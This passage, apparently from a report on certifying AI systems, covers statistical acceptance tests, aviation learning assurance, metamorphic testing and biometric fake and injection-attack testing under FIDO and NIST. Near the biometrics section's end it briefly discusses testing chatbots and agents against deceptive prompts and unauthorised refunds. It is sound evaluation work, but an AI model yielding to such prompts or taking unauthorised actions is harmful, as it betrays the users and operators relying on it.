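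The test protects buyers from systems that miss the requirement, but it can also fail systems that meet it. With 1,000 cases, a system with a true error rate of 3% passes about 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4%, which also meets the requirement, passes only about 41% of the time. Developers who want to be fairly sure of the certificate have to get the error rate well below the limit or pay for more labelled cases.

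A pass covers only the chosen metric, and a plain error rate can be badly misleading, as Renault's weld inspection shows. Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a public competition held in 2025, supplied 22,851 photographs of welds, of which 500 showed defects. A program that approved every weld would be wrong on 2.2% of them. In a random sample of 1,000, it would make about 22 errors and pass the 5% test despite missing every defect.

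The competition's organisers avoided this by penalising a missed defect much more heavily than a false alarm. A certifier could set a separate limit on missed defects, but checking it would take more data. A random sample of a thousand welds with this mix would include about 22 defective ones. Even if the system caught them all, the tester could conclude only that its miss rate was below about 13%, using the exact version of the rule of three. The tester would have to seek out more defective welds and adjust the calculation to account for that selection.

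### Vague domains and changing use

All of this depends on how the domain is defined. Nessler and colleagues compare a vaguely specified system to a knife that is sold for cutting vegetables but squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen. With a definition that loose, two honest testers could draw quite different samples, get different error rates and have no way to decide which rate belongs on the certificate. Auditors have encountered real cases, such as a developer who trained and tested a system on data from German-speaking countries but meant to sell it across Europe.

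The weld competition had a better definition than most. It specified a range of brightness, rotation of up to 10 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres. Outside those limits, the system had to answer "unknown" and pass the image to a human operator. But the organisers said only that blur, which comes from vibration on the production line, could vary, so a tester would have to guess how much counts as normal.

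No definition can be complete, because people read the same text differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product-liability law and ask how an average informed user would understand the definition. This is sensible, but it means a precise-looking confidence level depends partly on a judgement about wording.

Even a well-defined domain can stop matching the actual use. The scratch detector's certified accuracy of 69% was correct for the factory's original mix of parts. If the factory starts making as many red parts as blue ones, accuracy falls to 45%, even though the software hasn't changed.

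The catalogue therefore requires monitoring. For images, one method is to have a neural network reduce each picture to a short list of numbers, then test statistically whether the numbers from recent pictures are distributed differently from those from old ones. This works without labels, but it would also flag harmless changes, such as a shift towards parts that the system handles well. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want developers to check performance too wherever they can get labelled data.

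### Altered inputs

A random sample may contain few difficult cases, and labelling more is expensive. Testers can avoid this labelling with metamorphic testing, in which they alter inputs in ways that let them infer how the system should respond. For example, a slightly blurred photograph of a weld should get the same verdict as the sharp one, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the weld is sound.

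*Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from the French public research institute CEA-List, describes AIMOS, a tool that automates such tests. The user chooses an alteration, limits its strength and states how the output should respond. AIMOS generates the altered inputs, runs the model on the original and altered inputs, and counts how often the output responds as specified. *AIMOS* (Lemesle, Varasse and colleagues, 2023), presented at a safety conference, describes the tool's industrial application.

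Renault supplied photographs of rear-axle welds and several competing models. AIMOS made the pictures progressively blurrier or changed their exposure, within limits agreed beforehand, and CEA-List ranked the models by how stable their outputs remained. Renault planned to build AIMOS into its quality control.

The expected output can also change with the input. Airbus provided the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which should recommend a left turn in one situation and a right turn in its mirror image. According to *CAISAR* (2022), which describes a related verification platform, AIMOS computes the mirrored answer itself and compares it with the network's. In CEA-List's results, 42 of the networks responded consistently more than 95% of the time, and the other three only 60% to 70% of the time. The test found this difference between networks that look alike in code, and it required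 no labelled encounters.

Like robustness proofs, though, these tests measure consistency, not correctness, so the program that approves every weld would come first in Renault's ranking. Artificial blur may also differ from the blur a vibrating camera produces, and TÜV Austria's auditors consider it a mistake to simulate operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures. So metamorphic tests can add to the random sample but can't replace it. Companies also seem to have been slow to adopt them. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), which reviews the method for models that work with program code, found mostly academic studies and little industrial use.

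### Two broader schemes

A Swiss project with the certification company CertX started from existing rules instead of a central test. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues extracted objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which are procedures, documents or technical methods. For example, to meet the objective of defining performance metrics, the applicant chooses metrics for each task, states the performance expected on training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice.

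The described version of the catalogue has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. They are spread very unevenly, with 62 objectives for human oversight and two for safety. This probably reflects which topics the source documents cover most, and how the team sorted the objectives, more than what is likely to go wrong.

The most original part is a list of 95 technical methods for checking properties such as robustness and explainability, since the standards mostly don't specify how to check them. The team built an automated pipeline to run such methods and tracked the requirements in Jira, a project-management program. This makes the scheme easier to apply than 38 separate documents. It is less clear what a buyer could learn about error rates from a pass, because an applicant can meet the objective on metrics without reaching any particular level.

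*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, June 2026) describes a still broader prototype from Carnegie Mellon University. An outside assessor interviews everyone from the executives to the people affected, collects data, code and documents, and grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. The final report places the whole system in one of four classes. The lowest is reserved for organisations that didn't give the assessor enough access, which is a good idea because it stops a refusal to share information from looking like a neutral gap in the report.

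The team tried the procedure on two systems. The first was a document-tagging tool that a large firm had already abandoned. From four interviews, the team learned that managers had pushed for the tool largely to show that they were doing something with AI. They had not properly consulted the intended users, and one designer spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". The second system, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed about it wanted to know how the model affected people later in the process but had no way to find out.

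An accuracy test would have missed both problems. TÜV Austria's catalogue might have caught the first, since it also requires a clear business case. But the trials were a weak test of the prototype. Kim and colleagues applied their grading scheme to both systems without collecting the data, performance figures or documentation, so they did little to test how well the scheme assesses outcomes. Both trials also reviewed existing projects, so they didn't test the harder task of predicting a failure.

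Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also commented on the design. Most found it comprehensive, but one thought it too general, and another couldn't imagine any of their past employers submitting to third-party assurance. PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

### Retraining

The acceptance test measures one trained model. Retraining changes the weights, and Nessler and colleagues warn that slight differences in the training set-up can produce very different models, so strictly speaking the old result doesn't apply to the retrained model. Yet retraining is a standard response to drift, and a company that retrains every month would produce a dozen models between TÜV Austria's annual audits.

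Knoblauch and Großmann (2023), in *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning*, propose to automate the audit. Human experts work mainly at the start, when the company lists its risks and chooses requirements, measurements, acceptable values and how often to check them, and an auditor verifies the whole set-up. From then on, software collects evidence whenever the company retrains the model, and at set intervals during use. It sends the evidence to the auditor's system, which compares the values with the agreed limits and reports to the certification body. A public registry then shows a new certificate or the withdrawal of the old one.

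Since the evidence comes from the company's own computers, the company could falsify it. The auditor therefore takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code and settings, and the auditor's system checks a signature with every delivery of evidence. A person must inspect the measuring software again after any change. The fingerprint can show that the approved software ran, but the company could still have fed it false data.

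An earlier version of the method worked in a cloud security pilot with banking partners. For machine learning, Knoblauch and Großmann had only a technical demonstration in 2023 and were planning a trial on images of energy infrastructure.

The worked example requires at least 95% of customer records to be complete and correctly formatted. A program can check this in seconds, but a correctly formatted address can still be wrong. The acceptance test is harder to automate because it needs new cases with correct labels, which people have to supply for many applications. At 1,000 cases per version, weekly retraining would use 52,000 labelled cases a year. Reusing old cases would save money, but the engineers would gradually learn what is in the test, which is the same problem that fixed test sets have.

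Repeated testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. A model with an error rate at the 5% limit has up to a 5% chance of passing. If a company submits ten such versions, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. For ten versions, the permitted risk per test would drop from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of errors allowed in 1,000 cases from 38 to 32. The certifier has to know the number of versions in advance, or at least cap it, but a company that retrains whenever it likes may not be able to predict how many it will submit.

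## Aviation: extending design and coding norms to neural networks

Like LNE, civil aviation authorities certify software mainly by examining how its developers work. Their requirements are far stricter, though, and a manufacturer that ignores them will struggle to get an aircraft approved. Since 2019, regulators and manufacturers have been trying to extend this method to neural networks.

### What DO-178C requires

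The standard for ordinary flight software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how much evidence they need.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
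| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | Standard doesn't apply |

A level A project has 71 objectives to meet, and a level D project has 26.

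Developers write down what the system must do, break each requirement into smaller ones and write code for those. At the higher levels, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must trace forward to code and tests. If a reviewer finds code that doesn't trace to any requirement, either someone forgot to write the requirement or the program does something it wasn't meant to do.

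Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests have run. For example, a warning might sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either below 500 feet or has its flaps set for landing. At level C, the tests must run the line that sounds the warning. At level B, they must also include a case where the warning does not sound. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four tests.

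The higher levels require someone other than the author to do many of these checks. That person can work for the same company, so the outside check comes from the aviation authority, which examines the evidence before approving the aircraft or equipment.

DO-178C has no counterpart to TÜV Austria's acceptance test, and nobody measures a failure rate. Authorities accept that serious errors will be rare enough if the developers have done the work the standard requires.

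### Where coverage fails

A single test can meet the coverage requirements for the code that runs a neural network. The code is a few lines of arithmetic, and its main decision is whether a sum is positive. One photograph will make some sums positive and others negative, so it can run every line and take that decision both ways. Since the decision has only one condition, this would satisfy even level A. The test would show that the arithmetic works, but almost nothing about how the network will respond to a different photograph.

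Tracing also fails, because a requirement such as "output the position of the runway" corresponds to all the weights together, and no reviewer can say which requirement a particular weight serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the committee drafting a new standard, describes this gap in learned systems, where the machine develops the low-level design and engineers can't trace it directly to what the system is supposed to do.

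### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to scrutinise a neural network's data and training as well as its code. It calls this learning assurance and developed much of it with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that builds autopilot software, in two projects between 2019 and 2021. EASA described the first project's report as "a first major step" in defining the process.

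Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W, which adds these steps in the middle:

1. **Data management.** Engineers collect and label data that meet the requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
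2. **Preparation.** They choose the metrics, the candidate designs and the computers for training.
3. **Training.** They train the candidates and compare them on the validation set.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** They run the chosen model on the test set, study its failures and work out how well its performance should carry over to new inputs.
5. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
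6. **Verification of the converted model.** They check that it is still accurate, fits in memory and answers in time.
7. **Independent verification of data and learning.** They confirm that the data matched the requirements and that the team used them correctly throughout.

The validation set can't also serve as the test set, because engineers use it repeatedly while choosing a model. Steps 5 and 6 matter because conversion can change the model's outputs. Without them, the evidence would apply to the version on the developer's computer instead of the one installed on the aircraft.

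All of this assumes a defined application domain, and developers have to show that their data cover it. They also have to show that the data are representative, which is harder because the mix of conditions must match real flights.

### Landing guidance

The first EASA project used a visual landing guidance system as its example. Daedalean then took such a system through the W-shaped process in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) gives the details. Daedalean wrote the report under contract, and it is not FAA policy.

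A camera on a small aircraft photographs the view ahead. One network finds the runway in the 12-megapixel picture. A group of four networks, each with about 2.25 million weights, then receives a cut-out of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates six geometrical quantities, such as the position of the point where the runway's edges would meet. The system treats an estimate as less certain when the four networks disagree. Ordinary software converts the estimates into the aircraft's position relative to the runway and smooths the result over time.

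The sample requirements define the application domain mostly in numbers. The runway must be completely visible and between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, with the aircraft 100 to 2,300 feet above the ground. The picture must also fall within set limits for brightness, contrast and sharpness. The sharpness limit defines how much blur counts as normal, which Renault's weld competition left open, and software can check it on every frame.

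Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled photographs from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus over 30,000 synthetic ones. About 85% went into the training set, which altered copies expanded to around 100 million images. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to label a frame. The company stored a digital fingerprint with each set of files, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to the flights that supplied its data.

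Daedalean separated its data sets more carefully than the pneumonia study, in which the same patients appeared in both the training and evaluation data. It kept whole landing approaches out of training for three of its validation sets, and whole runways for a fourth. Results on the fourth set indicate how the network would perform at an airfield that was not in its training data.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage was incomplete. They divided the range of each of three position measurements into ten parts, which gives 1,000 combinations, and had pictures for about 700. LNE calculates its coverage rate the same way. The combinations without pictures were positions that are dangerous to fly, such as very close to the runway but far off to one side. A pilot who strays into such a position may need good guidance more than anyone. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and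 runways wider than 50 metres, and included too little bad weather.

In March 2021 the system guided 18 approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present. It temporarily lost track of the runway on two of them. On the second flight it gave slightly inaccurate guidance because of a wrong entry in the runway database, not a fault in the network.

### How tight the error bound was

Learning assurance is supposed to produce a bound on how wrong the network will be on pictures it has never seen. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated one from test results. They first divided each error by the uncertainty that the network itself had reported, so a value of 1 means an error of one standard deviation. If these values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the average over n independent test pictures lies within

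ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

of the true average, except with probability δ. Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which describes the tails of the normal curve.

They assumed a cautious upper bound of 5 for σ and a value of one million for n. They divided a total risk of one in ten million among 12 statements, as in the Bonferroni correction, so δ was about one in 120 million. The inverse error function then gives roughly 4.07, and ε is 1.414 × 5 × 4.07 / 1,000, or 0.029. For the horizontal position of the point where the runway's edges meet, the average observed error was 0.284, so the true average should lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

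The million test pictures behind this narrow margin did not exist. Daedalean had not collected a test set, because the system was still at the design stage and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. The calculation assumed, "optimistically" in the report's word, that a million test pictures would have given the same results as the validation data. The four validation sets with unseen approaches or runways held about 8,000 pictures in total. With n = 8,000, the formula gives a margin of 0.32, which is larger than the measured error.

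The network's errors were clearly biased on one runway, probably because the network had too little training data for that runway. Balduzzi and colleagues also left this runway out, because the bias would have distorted a later calculation. But a bound for runways in general should include the one where the network did badly.

Even a real set of a million pictures might give a much weaker guarantee than the formula gives, because consecutive video frames are far from independent. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting the pictures would take 46 hours of flight at six frames per second, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. If each approach lasted 90 seconds, those 46 hours would contain around 1,850 approaches. In the worst case, where all the frames of an approach share the same error, n would effectively be 1,850 and the margin 0.67. The true margin would fall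 between 0.029 and 0.67.

The bound also concerns the average error and its spread, while accidents come from rare large errors. The normal distribution fitted the observed errors well in the middle and worst at the extremes.

Other methods calculate a bound from the training data and the complexity of the trained network, without a separate test set, but these bounds are much looser. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network that got 65% right in practice. They recommend using such bounds to detect overfitting and relying on large test sets for the performance figures.

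### What proof adds: ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a more favourable case. Their weights take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a table of recommended manoeuvres of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds) and scores five possible advisories.

Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write requirements about them that a verifier can check. The proofs by Katz and colleagues, such as the one about "clear of conflict", therefore give an assurance about the network's behaviour that no coverage measurement can. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets applicants use proofs instead of some tests.

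Some other proposed properties turned out to be false. Even the proven ones still require the implementation steps of the W-shaped process, because the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently from the verifier. Proof is much less useful for the landing system, because a runway in a photograph is as hard to define as a pedestrian.

### Where the rules stand

EASA sorts AI systems into its own levels, which describe how much the human does and are separate from DO-178C's levels of harm. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. Four documents matter most in late 2026:

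| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Draft; consultation ended in August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed rule; comments closed in March 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development of certain learned systems, up to level C | Draft; due on 31 December 2026 |

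EASA's Issue 02 is 283 pages long. The proposed third issue (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

EASA proposed the rule in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not answered the comments as of September 2026, and a second proposal still has to apply the general specifications to each area of aviation.

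SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, which would supply the kind of detailed development process that DO-178C supplies for ordinary software. In 2021 Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022, but SAE's first ballot closed only in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives the end of December as the target and lists a supporting report on use cases for mid-2027.

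The draft that the committee presented in 2025 covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. Developers can't use it if the safety analysis puts the system above level C. The committee describes this limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties".

### The pilot as backup

A system's level depends heavily on who is flying. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed the landing system twice, first as an adviser to a pilot in daylight and good visibility, then as part of an aircraft that lands itself:

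| Failure | Pilot lands, system advises | System lands |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't find the runway, no warning | Minor | Minor |
| Stops giving guidance, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Gives wrong guidance, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Stops monitoring itself | Major | Catastrophic |
| **Resulting level for guidance and monitoring** | **C** | **A** |

The network is the same in both columns, but it needs only level C in the first because the analysis assumes that a pilot will look out of the window, notice the error and correct it. That is plausible in good weather, but EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust such systems too much and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". For example, a pilot may check the guidance less carefully after it has been correct on 500 landings.

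Public documents show no approvals beyond this advisory role, and it is uncertain whether any system has been approved even for that. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, an EASA official said that an AI-based traffic detector could be certified early in 2026. Such a detector helps the pilot spot other aircraft, so the pilot is again the backup. But EASA's September paper lists no approved system and describes assistance to aircrew as something the industry is still exploring. The new standard would not offer a route to approval at levels A and B.

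### Can the method reach critical functions?

Supporters regard advisory systems as a starting point. Daedalean's chief executive argued in Aviation Today (2021) that these are "use cases which carry actual safety risks", so showing that one is safe would be a large step for the industry. EASA is also preparing for more automation through its work on Level 3. More automation does not necessarily make software more safety-critical, since a small drone could fly itself over empty fields without endangering many people.

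Their best technical argument is that the network does not have to be nearly perfect by itself. In the analysis of the self-landing aircraft, wrong guidance is catastrophic only if nothing detects it. If an independent monitor detects the error and the aircraft breaks off the landing, the failure is minor. The monitor could be ordinary software that compares the guidance with other sensors, and engineers could certify it under DO-178C. This would work if the monitor catches every dangerous error and rarely fails together with the network. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting among several program versions applies here too, because somebody has to show that the monitor's failures are independent of the network's.

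Others doubt that the process is specific enough yet. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the system's operation into evidence about the network. Two applicants could therefore define quite different domains for the same landing system and both believe they had complied.

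People also disagree about what a good process proves. Supporters can fairly point out that nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours for ordinary level A software either. But reviewers can check what each line of ordinary software is for, and learning assurance has no equivalent check for a network's weights. It relies much more on measured performance, so the amount of data limits the claims it can support.

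By that standard, the committee's limit at level C is about right. For large aircraft, the usual target for a major failure is less than one in 100,000 flight hours. The rule of three requires 300,000 hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would complete that in one year. For a hazardous failure, the target is less than one in 10 million hours, and the same fleet would need a century to fly enough hours.

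## Face and fingerprint recognition: certification by presenting fakes

Unlike landing systems, the sensors that unlock phones and bank accounts face people who try to fool them. A random sample of ordinary users would contain almost no such attempts, so TÜV Austria's kind of acceptance test would reveal little about them. Testing laboratories therefore make fake faces and fingers and present them to the sensor. Villani's team proposed testing recruitment websites in a similar way, by sending them false CVs. Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their bodies, has the most developed certificate of this kind.

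### Counting accepted fakes

The usual method comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, which specifies how laboratories should test and what they should report, but not the pass mark, which others set. The standard's term for using a fake is "presentation attack". It covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a camera or fingerprint reader, and not the security of the system as a whole (ISO/IEC, 2023).

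The laboratory first enrols volunteers by recording their real faces or fingerprints in the system. Technicians then make copies, such as printed photos, videos replayed on a screen, masks or moulded fingers. They present each copy to the sensor repeatedly and count how often the system accepts it. The volunteers also use the system normally, to check that it doesn't stop fakes simply by rejecting everyone.

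The laboratory calculates two error rates, the share of genuine users that the system rejects and the share of fakes that it accepts. It calculates the second rate separately for each method of making fakes.

A sensible certifier judges a system by the type of fake it accepts most often, because an average over types can be badly misleading. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 types of fake, with 150 presentations of each, and the system rejects every fake of 13 types but accepts every fake of the last one. Its average acceptance rate is only 150 / 2,100, or 7.1%, but anyone who learns to make that last type will get in every time. With a 15% limit on the average, a system could pass even if it accepted every fake of two types.

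The result also depends on how good the fakes are, because a laboratory using poor ones could make a weak system look secure. The standard recommends repeated rounds of testing to find effective fakes, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023).

### FIDO's pass marks

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords, issues certificates based on this method. They cover the sensors in devices such as phones and, since 2024, services that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Laboratories accredited by FIDO run the tests.

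The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls for 15 volunteers and 14 types of fake. A layperson could make the six simpler types within a day, for instance from a photo on social media. The other eight take up to a week, some skill or better source material. The laboratory makes one fake of each type for each volunteer, 210 in all, and presents each one ten times.

| Certificate | Most fakes accepted, any one type | Most fakes accepted, all types together | Most genuine users rejected |
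|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | No separate limit | 7% (level 1), 5% (level 1+) |
| Devices, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | No separate limit | 7% (level 2), 5% (level 2+) |
| Remote face verification | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) | 5% or 7%, depending on level and source of the photo |

FIDO also limits how often a system may confuse one person with another. At the "plus" levels this limit is 1 in 10,000, while the 7% limit for fakes is 700 times as high. Advertisements use figures like the 1 in 10,000, which covers strangers who present their own face or finger. FIDO warns that it provides no information about dedicated attacks.

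Attackers may also get several tries, though FIDO requires face verification services to stop a user after five. If each try with a fake had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.93^5, or 30%. Tries with the same fake are probably not independent, so the real figure would be between 7% and 30%.

The pass marks used to be much looser. A draft from January 2018 set a limit of 20% for most types but allowed nearly 50% for one of the six simpler types and one of the four harder ones. In 2020 FIDO lowered the limit to 7%. A year later it introduced the 15% limit for a lower level of certificate, cut the number of volunteers from 25 to 15 and raised the number of harder types from six to eight. FIDO loosened the limit on rejecting genuine users, from 3% in a 2017 draft to 5% in 2020. Some loosening makes sense, since a system that rejects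 more fakes will usually reject more real people too.

Several rules keep the laboratory and the vendor from skewing the result. The vendor sets the system's sensitivity before the test and can't change it afterwards. The laboratory must check that its fakes are good enough, for example by trying them on a system without fake detection. FIDO approves the choice of types of fake, and at least four of the harder types must suit the product's technology.

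Under a rule more generous to vendors, the laboratory sends them its recipes and materials "well in advance of testing". Nessler and colleagues, by contrast, want the engineers to receive no information about the test cases. A vendor who knows the recipes can train a detector on fakes made the same way, and the detector may then score better than it would on an unfamiliar type. Buyers can't easily check for this, because only the vendor may pass on the laboratory's report.

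### What 150 presentations can show

If a system accepts none of 150 presentations of one type of fake, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2% on its true acceptance rate for that type, with 95% confidence. This assumes 150 independent trials, but the laboratory presents 15 fakes ten times each, and a badly made fake may fail all ten times for the same reason. Daedalean's video frames had the same problem. In the worst case, the laboratory has only 15 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 18%.

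FIDO also doesn't allow for sampling error when it counts accepted fakes, although it does for rejected users. A system that accepts 10 of 150 fakes meets the 7% limit, but its true acceptance rate could be as high as 11%, even if the trials are independent.

Testing many types of fake makes up for much of this. A system with a true rate of exactly 7% on every type would pass the test for any one type about half the time, but would pass all 14 only about once in 10,000 attempts. With a true rate of 3%, it would pass all 14 about 92% of the time. Vendors therefore need a wide margin, and FIDO expects them to aim for one. The certificate gives less protection when a system is weak against only one type. A system that accepts 10% of the fakes of one type and none of the others would still pass about one time in ten.

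These figures apply only to the types of fake that the laboratory tried. FIDO leaves out the hardest category, fakes that need experts, special equipment or more than a week to make. This category includes silicone masks and realistic videos of a real person made with the more sophisticated deepfake tools. FIDO has tested videos from cheap, widely available tools since 2023, but the line between cheap and sophisticated tools moves quickly, and FIDO acknowledges that it will have to update its categories.

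### NIST's evaluation

Independent results show how much the type of fake matters. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a report for NIST, the US standards institute, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 fake-detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 genuine ones. NIST published the results by name but did not certify anything.

The table shows the share of fakes that an algorithm missed when its sensitivity was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos. All the fakes imitate another person. The last column gives the results of one algorithm, from the American company ID R&D, for every type of fake.

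| Type of fake | Best algorithm for that type | ID R&D's idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or replayed photo | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 42% |

A buyer who tested idrnd-001 only with photos would have thought it perfect. On type 4, even the best algorithm missed about one fake in eight. Some algorithms could catch 99% of type 4 fakes, but the one that did so with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20% of genuine photos.

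NIST at first meant to keep all the types of fake secret, to discourage tuning, but then disclosed those that several developers detected well. This left the harder types undisclosed, so algorithms' failures on them don't show that the cause was developers' inability to prepare.

Ngan and colleagues also added up the scores of four of the better algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation, which suggests that the four made partly different mistakes.

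These were prototypes from early 2023 that worked only from stored images. Complete systems can also use special sensors or ask the user to move. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reported that an ID R&D product detected every fake in a later test by the US Department of Homeland Security. The department did not name the vendors, so the public knows the product was ID R&D's only because the company identified itself.

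### Bypassing the camera

An attacker can also skip the camera and feed a recorded or synthetic video directly into the software, which is called an injection attack. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a biometric system can be attacked at nine points, and the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only one of them, presentation to the sensor.

This gap matters more because systems now detect fakes well. Kévin Carta, the director of a testing laboratory, explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best systems easily spot a video shown on a screen, so attackers have a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also much easier to repeat on a large scale than holding up a mask.

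NIST's evaluation excluded injection. For face verification, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections against injection and the laboratory to check the documents. A service can therefore earn the certificate after 2,100 presentations of fakes without anyone trying to inject a video. FIDO says future versions may include injection attempts.

In Europe, the standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing resistance to injection attacks, in November 2024. It was still the only such specification in operation in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ISO and IEC are developing an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, and plan to publish it in 2027, as Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported.

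In the first working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), testers look for a way in and record a vulnerability if they find one they can repeat. The draft has no equivalent of FIDO's 7%. Testers instead rate how hard the attack was, based on the time, expertise and equipment it took. An attack harder than the certificate's level doesn't count against the product. At the middle level, testers spend 25 working days and try at least ten types of false data and two methods of injection. The top level requires at least 30 days, 15 types and three methods.

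In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Hughes described the ISO project and contrasted the statistics of biometric testing with the security specialist's question, "did I get in or not?" A mask may work on one try and fail on the next, so its success rate matters. The yes-or-no question suits injection because an attacker who has found a working injection can easily copy the file and send the same data thousands of times.

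However, a clean result shows only that one team did not get in with 25 days of effort. It doesn't give a failure rate, and a better team or a newer tool might have got in. The draft is also lenient about genuine users, with an example limit of 15% wrongly rejected. iProov (2026), a vendor, reported 1.3% in its own CEN/TS 18099 evaluation.

### Why the method works here

A face or fingerprint system only has to accept or reject. The technician who made a fake knows that the system should reject it, so no expert has to label the test cases. Expert labelling is a large expense in TÜV Austria's scheme.

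A laboratory can also cover many of the common methods of making fakes. Their number stays small because an attacker has to obtain somebody's likeness, make an object from it and hold it in front of a sensor. However, Ngan and colleagues call the set of possible fakes "open-ended", limited by the attacker's effort and ingenuity.

General-purpose models such as chatbots don't have a narrow task or a manageable list of fakes to test against. They accept any text, and anyone can write a new deceptive prompt in seconds and share it. China's regulators use a fixed bank of test questions, but such a bank can't cover the possible prompts the way 14 types cover the common fakes.

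Whether there is a clear right answer depends on the use. People can disagree about whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, which is why Nazeri and colleagues had to rely on a judge. But an agent either made an unauthorised refund or it didn't, so AIUC's testers can count failures on that task much as a biometric laboratory does. A prompt that works once can be copied exactly, like an injected video, so the injection test is probably the better template for chatbots and agents. It measures how much effort a skilled team needed to break in.

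## Certifying the training data: Fairly Trained and audits of data sets

Some certificates concern what went into a system rather than how it responds to tests. The best-known one for generative AI covers only whether the developer had permission to use its training data.

### Fairly Trained

Models that generate text, pictures or music learn from huge collections of existing work. Many developers copy that work from the web without permission and argue that "fair use", an exception in American copyright law, allows it. Ed Newton-Rex left one such developer, Stability AI, in November 2023. Two months later he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit certifying companies that don't rely on this argument.

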